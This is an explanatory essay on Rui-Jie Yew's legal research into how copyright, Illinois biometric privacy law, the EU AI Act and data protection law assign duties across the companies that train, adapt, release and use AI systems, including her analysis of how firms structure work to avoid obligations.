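# Rui-Jie Yew on where law should act in the making and use of AI systems

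## What is the AI pipeline, and what does Rui-Jie Yew say law gets wrong about it?

Rui-Jie Yew is a doctoral candidate in computer science at Brown University who works on the law of artificial intelligence. She previously earned a master's degree in technology and policy at MIT. She studies incentives, specifically how legal rules change what companies build and how companies can use the poor fit between technology and law to get ahead of competitors "by lowering legal costs", as she told Stuart-Cunningham (2024) in *Brown CS And CNTR PhD Student Rui-Jie Yew And Collaborators*.

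Yew's papers, most of them co-authored, deal with laws as different as American copyright and the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation of AI. In them she keeps returning to the problem that lawmakers and judges often reason as if a single company both builds an AI system and puts it to use, while in practice a chain of companies shares the work. The problem grows with the number of rules, because whoever drafts a rule has to decide which company in the chain will bear the duty. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count over 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025, nearly double the previous year's figure, and almost 150 that became law.

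### From data to use

The AI pipeline is the sequence of steps from collecting data, through training and adapting a model, to its release and use. Suppose an employer buys software that reads and ranks job applications. The vendor made it by adapting a language model, a program that produces text, from a larger AI company. A year later, someone notices that the software marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. Where did the fault come from, and who could have caught it?

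The problem may start with the training data. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) puts the amount of text used for OpenAI's 2020 GPT model at more than 45 terabytes, from sources such as books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An AI company may gather this text itself or use datasets that others have assembled. Whoever assembles a dataset decides what goes in and whether to keep a record of it, but cannot know that old forum posts and job advertisements will one day affect how a program assesses a CV. The record is often poor. *Break It Till You Make It* (Yew and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out that developers may have little reason to investigate whose work their datasets contain, and that a company can keep awkward information out of its own files by having third parties collect and label the data.

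Pre-training is the first, expensive round of training, on broad data and for no single application. A language model is usually trained to predict the next word, while the training procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Few companies can afford this. Yew and Hadfield-Menell describe a market divided between a few rich firms that pre-train models and many smaller ones that build on them. In the hiring example, the AI company is the upstream developer. It chooses the data, holds the weights and can run whatever tests it likes. If the training text often treats a career break as a mark against a candidate, the weights may carry that association. But the company has no vacancy and no applicants, and recruitment is one of thousands of possible uses for the model. It can guess at those uses and test its guesses, but it doesn't see how customers actually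 use the model.

The vendor, a downstream company, then fine-tunes the finished model, which means training it further, usually on a smaller dataset and for a narrower task. The dataset might be a few thousand past applications, each labeled with whether the person got the job. The vendor picks the examples and decides what counts as a good ranking. If recruiters used to pass over people with career breaks, fine-tuning on their decisions can strengthen any bias against such people that the model learned in pre-training, and a vendor who has never seen the pre-training data can't easily tell how much of the bias was already there.

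Yew and Hadfield-Menell describe fine-tuning as training the last layer of the network, as does *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025). That is one method, but engineers can also update every weight in the model, or add a small set of new weights and train only those. If anything, the simplification makes the legal problem look easier than it is. When a vendor trains only the last layer, the two companies' contributions sit in separate parts of the model and a court could at least try to tell them apart, whereas full fine-tuning mixes them through the same weights.

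The EU AI Act's main role, the provider, comes in at release. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The hiring tool has two providers. The AI company provides a general-purpose AI model, the Act's category for models that can serve many different tasks. The vendor provides an AI system for recruitment, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Providers write the documentation, state the intended purpose and decide how customers access the model. The form of access largely determines what the provider can find out afterwards. An AI company can monitor for problems, within the limits of its contracts, if it runs the model on its own servers, but it mostly can't if it publishes the weights for anyone to download.

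The last stage is use. The employer is the deployer, meaning a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. It chooses the vacancies, decides whether a recruiter will read the applications that the software ranked near the bottom, and may hold the only full record of whom it hired. The vendor gives it a list of scores, but it cannot see the weights, the vendor's examples or the text underlying them, and the rejected applicant usually knows even less.

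### Where the duty and the knowledge come apart

Other scholars describe the same chain. *Talkin Bout AI Generation* (2025) presents generative AI as a supply chain of connected stages, in which responsibility at one stage depends on events at another. For example, whether a system's output is lawful may depend on how someone else assembled the training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds that a different person could control each step. Yew is interested in what companies do once they notice this.

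Yew's papers share roughly the same claim, that a duty tied to one act, category or intended purpose can fail when companies split development among themselves, because no single company then has both the knowledge and the duty. In the hiring example, a ban on discriminatory rejections falls on the employer, who sent the rejections but cannot inspect the model. A duty to test a model for its intended purpose does little if the AI company never named recruitment as a purpose. Companies can also argue that their systems fall outside a regulated category. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian mention that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI policies that would cover a system only where AI is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. They suggest this could leave Workday room to argue that merely collating AI signals falls outside the rules.

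Other industries also split production among companies. Carmakers buy brakes from suppliers, and contracts and product liability law mostly settle who pays when the brakes fail. An employer could likewise demand test results from its vendor, and the vendor from the AI company, but a contract can pass along only information that someone has produced. Yew and Hadfield-Menell argue that AI is harder because extra rounds of training and extra companies weaken the traceable link between a piece of data and an output. Nobody can remove the faulty part of a hiring tool and identify its maker, as they could with a brake.

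### The Illinois face-data cases

The best court cases for this are in an early paper on biometric privacy, *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (Yew and Xiang, 2022), which reviews lawsuits over software that processes faces. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act covers the collection, possession, use, distribution and sale of biometric identifiers, including a "scan of face geometry", and lets people sue companies directly. Some settlements have been large, including Facebook's for $650 million and TikTok's for $92 million. Considered in terms of the pipeline, the cases in the paper show that the statute's reach varies from clause to clause.

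Several of the lawsuits involve the same dataset, IBM's Diversity in Faces. IBM took one million pictures of faces from a collection of more than 99 million Flickr photographs and extracted facial measurements from them. It released the dataset in response to the difficulty of building face recognition that works equally well for everyone. According to the lawsuits, Microsoft and Amazon then trained their own products on it. People in the photographs sued all three companies. Microsoft and Amazon argued that the consent requirement could not apply to them because they had no relationship with these people. The court disagreed, because a company needs consent when it "gets biometric data in some other way", which included getting it from IBM. The requirement therefore applied further down the pipeline, to the companies that trained on the data as well as the company that collected it.

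The clause against profiting from biometric data went differently, because judges looked for the data in the finished product. The plaintiffs suing Microsoft argued that their faces had improved its software, but the court required that the software give others access to the data, and the claim failed. The claim against Amazon survived, on the ground that the data was "so incorporated" into the product that marketing the product also spread the data. Yew and Xiang doubt that the two companies had used the faces very differently, since both had probably trained on them. In a third case, against Motorola Solutions, the plaintiffs' faces were instead in a mugshot database that the product would likely check at every search. Yew and Xiang object that when courts insist on singling out one person's data in the final product, they overlook how the company got hold of it, even though the product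 could not work without such data. Someone whose old CV ended up in the hiring tool's pre-training data would be in much the same position as the Microsoft plaintiffs.

These early rulings decided only whether a claim could go ahead, and Yew and Xiang stress that most companies settled before a court had clarified the technical questions. Still, the rulings suggest that splitting development does not free companies from every duty. The consent clause applied because it covered getting the data by any route, while claims under the profit clause failed because judges tied it to one point in the chain.

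A rule that follows the data also has drawbacks. The Illinois statute gives the same protection whether a company scans a face to add a cartoon filter or to sort people by demographic group for advertisers, although surveys find that people's attitudes depend heavily on the use. The statute doesn't cover photographs, but software that blurs faces to protect people may first have to locate their eyes, noses and mouths, and that step might itself require the consent of everybody in the picture. Some companies have responded by withholding products from Illinois, where Google disabled a selfie feature and Sony does not sell its Aibo robot dog. Yew and Xiang want lawmakers to consider the setting in which a company uses the technology as well as the source of its training data.

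They also discuss a case about who "possesses" data, in which Apple argued that it did not possess the face data its photo software generated because the data never left customers' devices. An Illinois federal court let the claim proceed, noting that customers could not switch the feature off. Yew returned to the question in a paper on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. *You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) argues that this can mean no company counts as responsible for collecting the data, or only the users do. The Apple ruling suggests that courts won't always accept this, at least where the company controls the software.

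### The papers and the view across them

The remaining papers cover other laws and other steps in the pipeline. *Break It 'Til You Make It* (Yew, 2024) develops the earlier workshop paper with Hadfield-Menell on who is responsible for copying when one company trains a model and another adapts it. The 2025 paper with Marino and Venkatasubramanian is about "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. *A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation* (Yew and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) is about penalty defaults, fallback rules unattractive enough that a better-informed company will reveal what it knows to avoid them.

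| Year | Paper | Co-authors | Law examined | Part of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Yew and Xiang | Alice Xiang | Illinois biometric privacy law | Data collection, training, finished product |
| 2022 | Yew and Hadfield-Menell | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | No single statute; a proposed default rule | Development, before harm occurs |
| 2023 | Yew and Hadfield-Menell | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | US copyright | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
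| 2024 | Yew | None | US copyright, indirect liability | Pre-training through to use |
| 2024 | Yew and colleagues | Lucy Qin, Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Data protection and privacy law | Data collection, training, use |
| 2025 | Yew and colleagues | Bill Marino, Suresh Venkatasubramanian | EU AI Act | Training, release, use |
| 2025 | Yew and Judge | Brian Judge | Data protection, copyright, new AI rules | Data collection through to release |

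In April 2026, the list of papers on Yew's homepage had none from that year and was missing the 2025 paper with Judge. It does include some work that isn't in the table, such as two technical papers from 2023 on image generators. One is about how well the generators imitate particular artists, and the other is about tracing the effect of their training data. *Compliance Cards*, a project on Yew's CV, is about automated checks against the EU AI Act for systems with complicated supply chains.

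None of these papers sets out a general theory, so the overall view described here is a reading across them. The abstract of Yew's master's thesis, *A Systems-Level Analysis of Algorithmic Regulation* (2023), comes closest to stating it. It discusses both the "mismatched application of laws to algorithmic systems" and rules that would encourage efforts to make harm more foreseeable. On this reading, lawmakers and courts should look at the pipeline as a whole. If a duty depends on a single act, category or purpose, companies that divide the work can end up, by accident or by design, in a position where one firm has the knowledge and another has the duty. The remedy is to place duties at more than one step and to give companies a reason to look for harm early and disclose what they find.

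Yew and Hadfield-Menell want developers of general-purpose models to evaluate downstream uses as well as monitor training, and Yew and Xiang ask for attention to the context where systems are used, so their position differs from "regulate upstream". In hiring, the AI company never meets the applicants and the employer cannot inspect the model, so a rule for either one alone would bind a firm that sees only part of the process. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives some outside support. It presents a mathematical model in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, one company builds a general-purpose technology and specialists adapt it. In this model, weak standards for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe than no regulation would, while suitable standards for both the company and the specialists improve safety and performance. Because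 the model is a simplified game, it shows that the effect can occur but not how often it does.

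## Who answers for copying when one company trains a model and another adapts it?

Yew examines split development most closely in copyright, in the 2023 workshop paper and its 2024 successor. Training a model on a song or a novel involves copying it, and copyright gives the owner control over copies. American law has no statutory exception for AI training, as Kochetkov (2026) explains in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*. A company that trains without permission therefore usually relies on fair use, a defense under which a court weighs the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market.

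Before the current lawsuits, several legal scholars had proposed ways to apply fair use to AI, and their tests mostly looked at what the finished system does. A program that sorts songs by genre makes a "non-expressive" use of them, because it extracts facts about the music without producing any for people to hear. Training it would be lawful under these tests. A program that writes songs makes an expressive use, so its developer has more to justify. Yew and Hadfield-Menell object that a freshly pre-trained model doesn't have an application yet. Engineers can adapt the same music model to classify genres or to complete melodies, so when a judge asks what the training was for, the company may have no answer or may choose the one that helps its case.

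### The Ariana Grande example

The workshop paper starts with a scenario in which a single company pre-trains a model on a large collection of recordings, including Ariana Grande's catalog, then fine-tunes it on examples of good and bad melody completions, none of them hers. The finished product generates a melody very close to Grande's "Thank U, Next", which goes viral and leads to a legal battle. Yew and Hadfield-Menell think a court might well find infringement, because the product is expressive and its output could compete with Grande's music.

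Then they divide the same work between two companies. Company A pre-trains an embedding model, which turns each song into a long list of numbers, with similar songs getting similar numbers. Company B adds a layer that generates melodies and trains it on a small set of public-domain tunes. The final system and its melody are the same as before. But A can now argue that it only analyzed the building blocks of music and produced numbers, which is hard to describe as copying an artist's expression. B can argue that it used nothing under copyright, and perhaps nobody on its staff has heard a Grande song. Pre-training is the only step that used Grande's recordings, but it is also the easiest to defend because it is furthest from any finished tune.

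Both defenses are weaker than they look. A's defense depends on its model being an embedding model, which cannot produce a tune by itself. Many pre-trained models can already write text or make images before anyone adapts them, and a company that pre-trained a song generator could hardly claim that it was only taking measurements. B's ignorance doesn't help it much, because infringement doesn't require intent. In 1976 a court held George Harrison liable for copying "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord", even though it accepted that the copying was subconscious. If the Grande melody got into B's system through A's weights, a court could decide that B had access to the song by way of A.

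### Copies made during training

A also had to copy the recordings to pre-train its model, and reproduction is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, whatever the model later produces. A therefore needs a fair use defense even if B never sells anything. The rulings so far suggest that A would have a decent chance if it obtained the music lawfully.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a central library was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and another judge approved the settlement in July 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The authors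 did not need to show that Claude had ever repeated any of their work. If A had taken Grande's songs from a pirate site, it could owe a lot of money whatever B did. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case over its Llama models. Courts call a use transformative when its purpose differs from the original work's, and Chhabria accepted that training a tool that can do many things was highly transformative. The lack of a fixed application, which Yew and Hadfield-Menell expected to trouble judges, counted in Meta's favor. But Meta won largely because the writers suing it had offered too little evidence of harm. Chhabria thought training would often be unlawful where a model could flood the market with competing works, even if none of them copied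 existing works. Mass Law Blog calls this a new theory of fair use that could significantly harm AI innovation if other courts adopt it.

Chhabria's theory matters when one company trains a model and another adapts it. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so much of any flood of competing works would come from other companies' products. The trainer's defense would then depend partly on how others use its model, which is close to what Yew and Hadfield-Menell want. The ruling applied only to the writers who had sued, and it left open a separate claim that Meta had shared books with others while downloading them.

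Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, using material that a contractor had prepared from Westlaw's case summaries. In 2025 a Delaware court rejected Ross's fair use defense, finding the use commercial and not transformative. The contractor's involvement did not change the result. Law360's *6 Copyright Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026* (2026) listed the appeal as still pending in July. Ross had a single application in mind, and the contrast with Anthropic and Meta fits the suspicion that a company does better in court when its model has no specific purpose. The comparison is imperfect evidence, since the outcomes may also reflect where the data came from, how directly the product competed and what type of system it was, as Kochetkov points out.

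In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues that developing new AI is itself a transformative purpose and that courts should analyze outputs separately, use by use, so close copies may still infringe. Lee's approach would give A a clear answer, but it would mostly leave Grande to pursue B and B's customers, who never used her recordings. A. Feder Cooper warns in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* against going further and making all generative AI lawful, because developers might then add generative components to other systems just to launder copyrighted works.

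Outputs are also hard for courts to examine. In October 2026, at a hearing in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery," according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She also complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue. Anthropic both trains and runs its models, so a judge who questioned A about B's outputs would presumably learn even less.

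### Is the model itself a copy?

In *Talkin Bout AI Generation*, Katherine Lee, Cooper and James Grimmelmann offer a theory of liability that would apply even when companies split development. They reason that if a model's outputs closely resemble a protected work, most of the information must have come from the model, because a short prompt cannot contain it. A court might therefore treat the released model as an unlawful reproduction of the work. Anyone who copied or distributed the model would then face direct liability. Splitting development would add to the companies' liability, because B would have copied the song just by downloading A's weights.

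This works only if the model has memorized the work. *Infringing AI* describes research showing that large models may memorize parts of their training data and can reproduce something very similar when given the right prompt. How much they memorize varies widely. Cooper and co-authors reported in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025) that one Llama model had memorized almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book, although even the largest models they tested had not memorized most books. Grande's biggest hits might be in A's weights in this sense, while a little-known songwriter in the same dataset would have no memorized copy to cite.

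Courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 an English judge held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the training images. A week later a Munich court held, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, that OpenAI's models did contain reproductions of song lyrics. Both were first-instance rulings, and both concerned companies that had developed their own models.

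The American case closest to the Grande example is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which a group of artists filed in January 2023. The artists sued Stability AI and Runway, which were involved in developing Stable Diffusion, and DeviantArt and Midjourney, which they accuse of building products with it. Judge William Orrick at first dismissed the claims against DeviantArt, partly because the artists had not given specific facts showing that it took part in gathering their images. The artists then argued that Stable Diffusion contains their works in compressed form. In August 2024 Orrick found this plausible enough for the copyright claims to continue, including those against DeviantArt. A company can therefore face a direct claim for using a model that another company trained, although the artists still have to prove that the model contains copies of their works.

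That proof will not come soon. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the hearing at which Orrick could decide claims without a trial is now set for September 29, 2027. He has set no trial date. EVOX, which licenses car photographs, has also sued both developers and DeviantArt in a newer case. In October 2026 the three companies asked the court to dismiss that case, arguing among other things that training was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

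No court appears to have reached a final decision on a model that one company trained and an unconnected company adapted. Even a decision in *Andersen* would not settle the Grande example, because Stable Diffusion could already produce images when DeviantArt got it. Nobody has yet tested the legal position of a company whose model could produce nothing until someone else adapted it.

### From Napster to Cox

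If A escapes direct liability, Grande could still try secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for helping or encouraging someone else's infringement. This is the main subject of the 2024 paper, in which Yew uses earlier lawsuits over copying technology to examine how AI companies may limit their liability. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) explains the background in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. A company could be vicariously liable if it had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement. It could be contributorily liable if it knew about the infringement and caused, encouraged or materially contributed to it. But in 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, because selling a product "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" does not make the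 seller liable for every buyer's infringement.

Napster, a music-sharing service, let people send each other files directly rather than through its servers, but it kept a central index of the files each user offered. In 2001 an appeals court found that Napster was probably liable because it could learn of specific infringing files, search for them in its index and bar the users responsible. Napster shut down because it could not comply with the resulting injunction.

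Grokster and StreamCast redesigned file sharing to avoid the same fate. Grokster spread its index across other computers, called supernodes, while StreamCast's software passed each search from one user's machine to the next. Once people had the software, neither company controlled how they used it, so a court could order the companies to do little. An appeals court accepted this arrangement, relying on the Sony case, but the Supreme Court reversed in 2005. It pointed to evidence that the companies wanted people to infringe: they had tried to attract former Napster users, had not tried to develop filters, and earned more advertising money the more people used the software. The Court added that a lack of filters alone would not have been enough to make them liable.

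After *Napster*, a company had reason to avoid a central index, and after *Grokster* it had reason to be careful about its advertising and internal emails. Yew and Hadfield-Menell expect developers of pre-trained models to find similar combinations of technical and organizational choices. A could release a general music model, never mention Grande, and leave the melody-writing to B. They acknowledge that the comparison is inexact, because file-sharing companies did not need anyone's songs to build their software. A needed songs to train its model, so it remains exposed to the direct claim over its training copies.

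A's position on secondary liability is much stronger now than when Yew wrote. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels sent the internet provider Cox over 163,000 notices about infringement by its subscribers. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement, and a jury awarded the labels $1 billion. On March 25, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Seven justices joined an opinion that limits contributory infringement to companies that induce infringement or provide a service "tailored" to it, meaning one without commercially significant lawful uses. A company is no longer liable just because it keeps providing a service to people it knows are infringing. The other two justices agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent, but would have left open liability for aiding and abetting.

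A's model can classify genres and suggest accompaniments, so it isn't tailored to infringement. Unless A promotes it as a way to get free Ariana Grande songs, a contributory claim against A would probably fail. It could fail even if A runs the model on its own servers, knows what B's customers are producing and could cut B off. Ochoa criticizes the majority for ignoring this continuing relationship. Sony had no further contact with someone who bought a video recorder, whereas Cox could stop serving a customer. Publishing a model's weights is more like Sony's sale, and hosting a model is more like Cox's service, but the majority's test treats them alike.

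The justices did not rule on vicarious liability. Before *Cox*, Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argued that a contract between a model trainer and a downstream company could lead to both types of secondary liability, and their argument about vicarious liability still stands. A might be at risk if it could supervise B and took a share of B's sales. A flat subscription fee would be safer, since the appeals court in *Cox* found that such fees did not come directly from infringement.

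Midjourney has already cited the decision to try to narrow a lawsuit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. The studios replied in August 2026 that Midjourney was misreading the decision and that they could still sue over intentional promotion of infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

### A duty of care towards authors

Yew and Hadfield-Menell propose that developers of general-purpose models owe authors a duty of care to monitor training and evaluate downstream uses. In the Grande example, A might have to record that her catalog was in the dataset and check how much of her melodies the model had absorbed. It would also have to consider what could happen if a company like B adapted the model to write songs. Public-interest researchers would face lighter standards than commercial developers.

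They suggest that judges could build this duty into existing doctrines such as secondary liability, where standards of oversight would help a court decide who was responsible. *Cox* has largely ruled this out, because the Court repeated that a company is not liable merely for failing to take steps against infringement. Similar proposals face the same difficulty. *Unsettled Law* (2024) recounts the law professor Oren Bracha's suggestion that developers be liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions. Ben Anderson would ask what model design was available and reasonable at the time, but he concedes that rapid change and secrecy would make this hard to establish. Congress could still pass such a rule, but Ochoa doubts that it could satisfy the major interest groups.

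Yew and Hadfield-Menell's other route, through fair use, is still available. A judge could ask whether A had examined which parts of an artist's expression its model captured, and whether it had looked for uses that would damage the artist's market. Because the defendant has to prove fair use, A's failure to investigate could count against it without any new statute. Still, none of the four factors mentions care, so the outcome could depend on whether the model ruined the market for someone's work, regardless of how careful the developer was or how good its records were.

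*Cox* also changes a company's incentive to investigate what its customers do. Under the older test, investigating might give the company the knowledge that made it liable. Investigating now carries less legal risk, but the company also has less reason to do it.

Authors can rarely find out whether a company used their work. Kochetkov examined 40 laws, rulings and policy documents from 2019 to 2026 and found none that created a general duty for developers to acknowledge to authors that their work was used in training. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but Kochetkov argues that this summary serves regulators better than rights holders. Governments are still considering how to divide responsibility. In August 2026 Singapore's Ministry of Law raised the division between AI developers and deployers in its *Public Consultation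 on AI and IP* (2026).

Yew and Hadfield-Menell concede that even a well-designed duty would leave some authors without a remedy. Copyright protects expression, so it may offer nothing to people whose work helps an autocomplete tool or an image classifier function but doesn't reappear in its output. Competition law, they think, might deal better with such harms. They also accept that case-by-case litigation is burdensome. The *Andersen* artists will have waited more than four and a half years for their main hearing. Yew and Hadfield-Menell still want to get copyright right, because it was among the first laws used against generative AI in the United States, and it can shape how companies build these systems until more suitable rules exist.

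## How can companies arrange their systems to fall under lighter rules?

The EU wrote its AI Act with the pipeline in mind, unlike copyright law, which predates generative AI. The Act gives separate duties to the companies that build, import, distribute and use AI systems, but companies can still look for ways around it. *Red Teaming AI Policy*, by Yew and colleagues, catalogs the ways they think likely. Their approach comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before hostile attackers do.

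Yew and colleagues count a strategy as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against its intent, and makes economic sense compared with ordinary compliance. The motive is mostly cost. They cite estimates that bringing a system into compliance can cost up to €400,000 and can add up to 17% to development costs. At that rate, a vendor that spends €2 million developing hiring software would pay another €340,000. Openly breaking the law could cost far more, which gives companies good reason to stay within the Act's wording. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue for practices the Act bans outright, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

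The criteria are hard to apply. The Act aims to promote innovation as well as to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company that avoids a duty can often claim to be serving innovation. Also, no one knows for certain what complies with the wording until a court rules, and if the court rejects a company's reading, the company will have been breaking the law all along.

Yew and colleagues sort the strategies into three tiers, according to how much of the Act a company escapes. A company can try to stay outside the Act's scope, claim an exemption, or accept that the Act applies and aim for a category with fewer duties. Each tier has a precedent in another industry. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers began using radiation and chemicals to produce similar crops that the rules didn't cover. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption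 for scientific research. Chrysler designed a 2001 model so that American regulators would treat it as a light truck, which had lighter environmental requirements.

### Scope: a human reviewer over the system

The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based" and operating with some autonomy. Suppose the hiring vendor's software scores applicants, but a recruiter must approve every rejection. The vendor could argue that the software only gives advice and has no real autonomy, so the Act doesn't apply. Legal scholars have described a similar tactic with American medical software, which can sometimes escape regulation if a medical professional reviews its output. The reviewer may not make anyone safer, because people tend to rely too much on advice from machines, and a recruiter with hundreds of rejections to approve may simply pass on the software's bias. The Act's requirements for human oversight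 could reduce this risk, but they wouldn't apply to a system outside its scope.

This argument now looks weak. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system is autonomous enough if it can generate an output that no human has controlled or exactly specified. A recommendation counts as an output, even if a person typed in the information used to produce it. The guidelines exclude only entirely manual systems. An applicant's score would therefore bring the hiring tool within the definition, whatever the recruiter does with it. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, but the Act's definition also mentions "recommendations", so a vendor would have trouble persuading the judges otherwise.

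A human reviewer could help the vendor more at the next step. The Act lets providers treat a system as not high-risk, even in a listed field such as recruitment, if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. Software that profiles people can't qualify, which should rule out most CV-ranking tools, but a program that sorts applications into folders might. Providers make this assessment themselves, but they must document their reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see it. They must also register the systems they judge not high-risk in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to reduce the information they must enter but kept the duty to register.

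Companies could also put conventional software between the AI and the user, which Yew and colleagues call "reverse AI washing". The Commission's guidelines make this easier by excluding some systems with a limited ability to analyze patterns. These include systems that speed up or approximate traditional optimization methods, and the guidelines mention linear and logistic regression. A vendor with a simple statistical scoring tool might try to use that exclusion.

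Another option is to run the AI outside the EU and have a person there use its output to make a decision about someone in Europe. The Act's drafters anticipated part of this by covering foreign companies whose output is intended for use in the EU. Courts may also be skeptical of such arrangements. Google argued in an Illinois biometric privacy case that its conduct took place on remote servers, but the court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from within the state.

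### Exemptions: research and open source without openness

The Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. An AI company could label a new model as research, keep talented staff away from competitors, patent the results and publish little that others can reproduce. If it later sells the model, the Act applies, but by then the company has developed the model under the exemption while outsiders learned almost nothing. Data can also leak from research into commercial projects, especially in large companies that don't keep good records of where their data came from.

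It is debatable whether secrecy defeats the purpose of this exemption. The exemption doesn't require publication, and Yew and colleagues rely on scholars who derive a duty of openness from the EU's wider science policy. A company could reply that the EU also wants private research and that patents are a normal result of it.

The provider of a general-purpose model qualifies for the open-source exemption if its license lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It then doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for the companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. It also wouldn't free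 the hiring vendor from its own duties, because the Act still covers open-source systems for high-risk uses.

"Open-washing" means claiming open-source status while withholding documentation, adding restrictive license terms or limiting access through sign-up forms. A company might also release a model that almost nobody else can afford to run. If the AI company open-washes its model, the hiring vendor may get the weights without the information it needs to find out why the software marks down career breaks. The Act would still exempt the AI company from explaining its model, even though the release was barely open.

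The Commission has since narrowed this route. In separate guidelines on general-purpose models, published in July 2025, it took the position that a license doesn't qualify if it restricts use to research or requires permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Llama appears to fail the Commission's test, although Meta calls it open source.

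### Categories: passing duties between provider and deployer

Providers have the most duties under the Act, so companies have an incentive to make someone else the provider. Suppose an AI company sells a general assistant and leaves recruitment out of its stated purposes. An employer then instructs the assistant to rank CVs. This changes the intended purpose to a high-risk one, so the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to manage the risks of a model it cannot inspect. The AI company would normally have to cooperate and share information, but the Act waives this duty if the company clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the instructions could therefore free the AI company from the provider role and leave the employer without the information it needs.

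The sentence wouldn't help if the company's advertising contradicted it, because the Act counts promotional material when determining a system's intended purpose. A narrow purpose can also be sincere. An AI company that forbids recruitment uses of its assistant and blocks attempts at them has reduced the risk. Yew and colleagues are concerned with companies that are deliberately "unimaginative" about what their customers will do. In their example, a company could present its product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools, and so face fewer requirements than the provider of a high-risk educational system.

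Deployers have an incentive to avoid changing a high-risk system too much, because a "substantial modification" turns a deployer into a provider. Suppose the employer wants the vendor's hiring tool to prefer a certain type of candidate. It could fine-tune the tool on past hiring decisions or write a prompt with a few examples of good candidates. The results may be similar, but Yew and colleagues expect deployers to choose prompting so that they can argue they haven't really changed the system.

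The Act's definition supports this argument less than they suggest. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The definition concerns the effect of a change, so prompting could qualify. In practice, though, a regulator may never learn about a prompt, whereas fine-tuning produces a new version of the model.

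Computing power matters more for general-purpose models. Under the July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the hiring vendor doesn't need to choose prompting over fine-tuning to avoid this role. It remains the provider of the hiring system but doesn't take on the model provider's duties. The threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how much a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior.

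The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Smaller models increasingly match larger ones, so a developer may be able to stay below the threshold without giving up much capability. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it first needs to know what the model can do. Yew and colleagues warn that developers could also game the capability tests that inform this classification.

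### The same pattern in data protection

Data protection laws mostly apply to personal data, and their requirements become lighter as the data becomes harder to link to a person. In *You Still See Me*, Yew and colleagues examine how companies can benefit from this at three stages of the pipeline. They assume that privacy techniques work as promised, so their argument doesn't depend on leaks or poor engineering.

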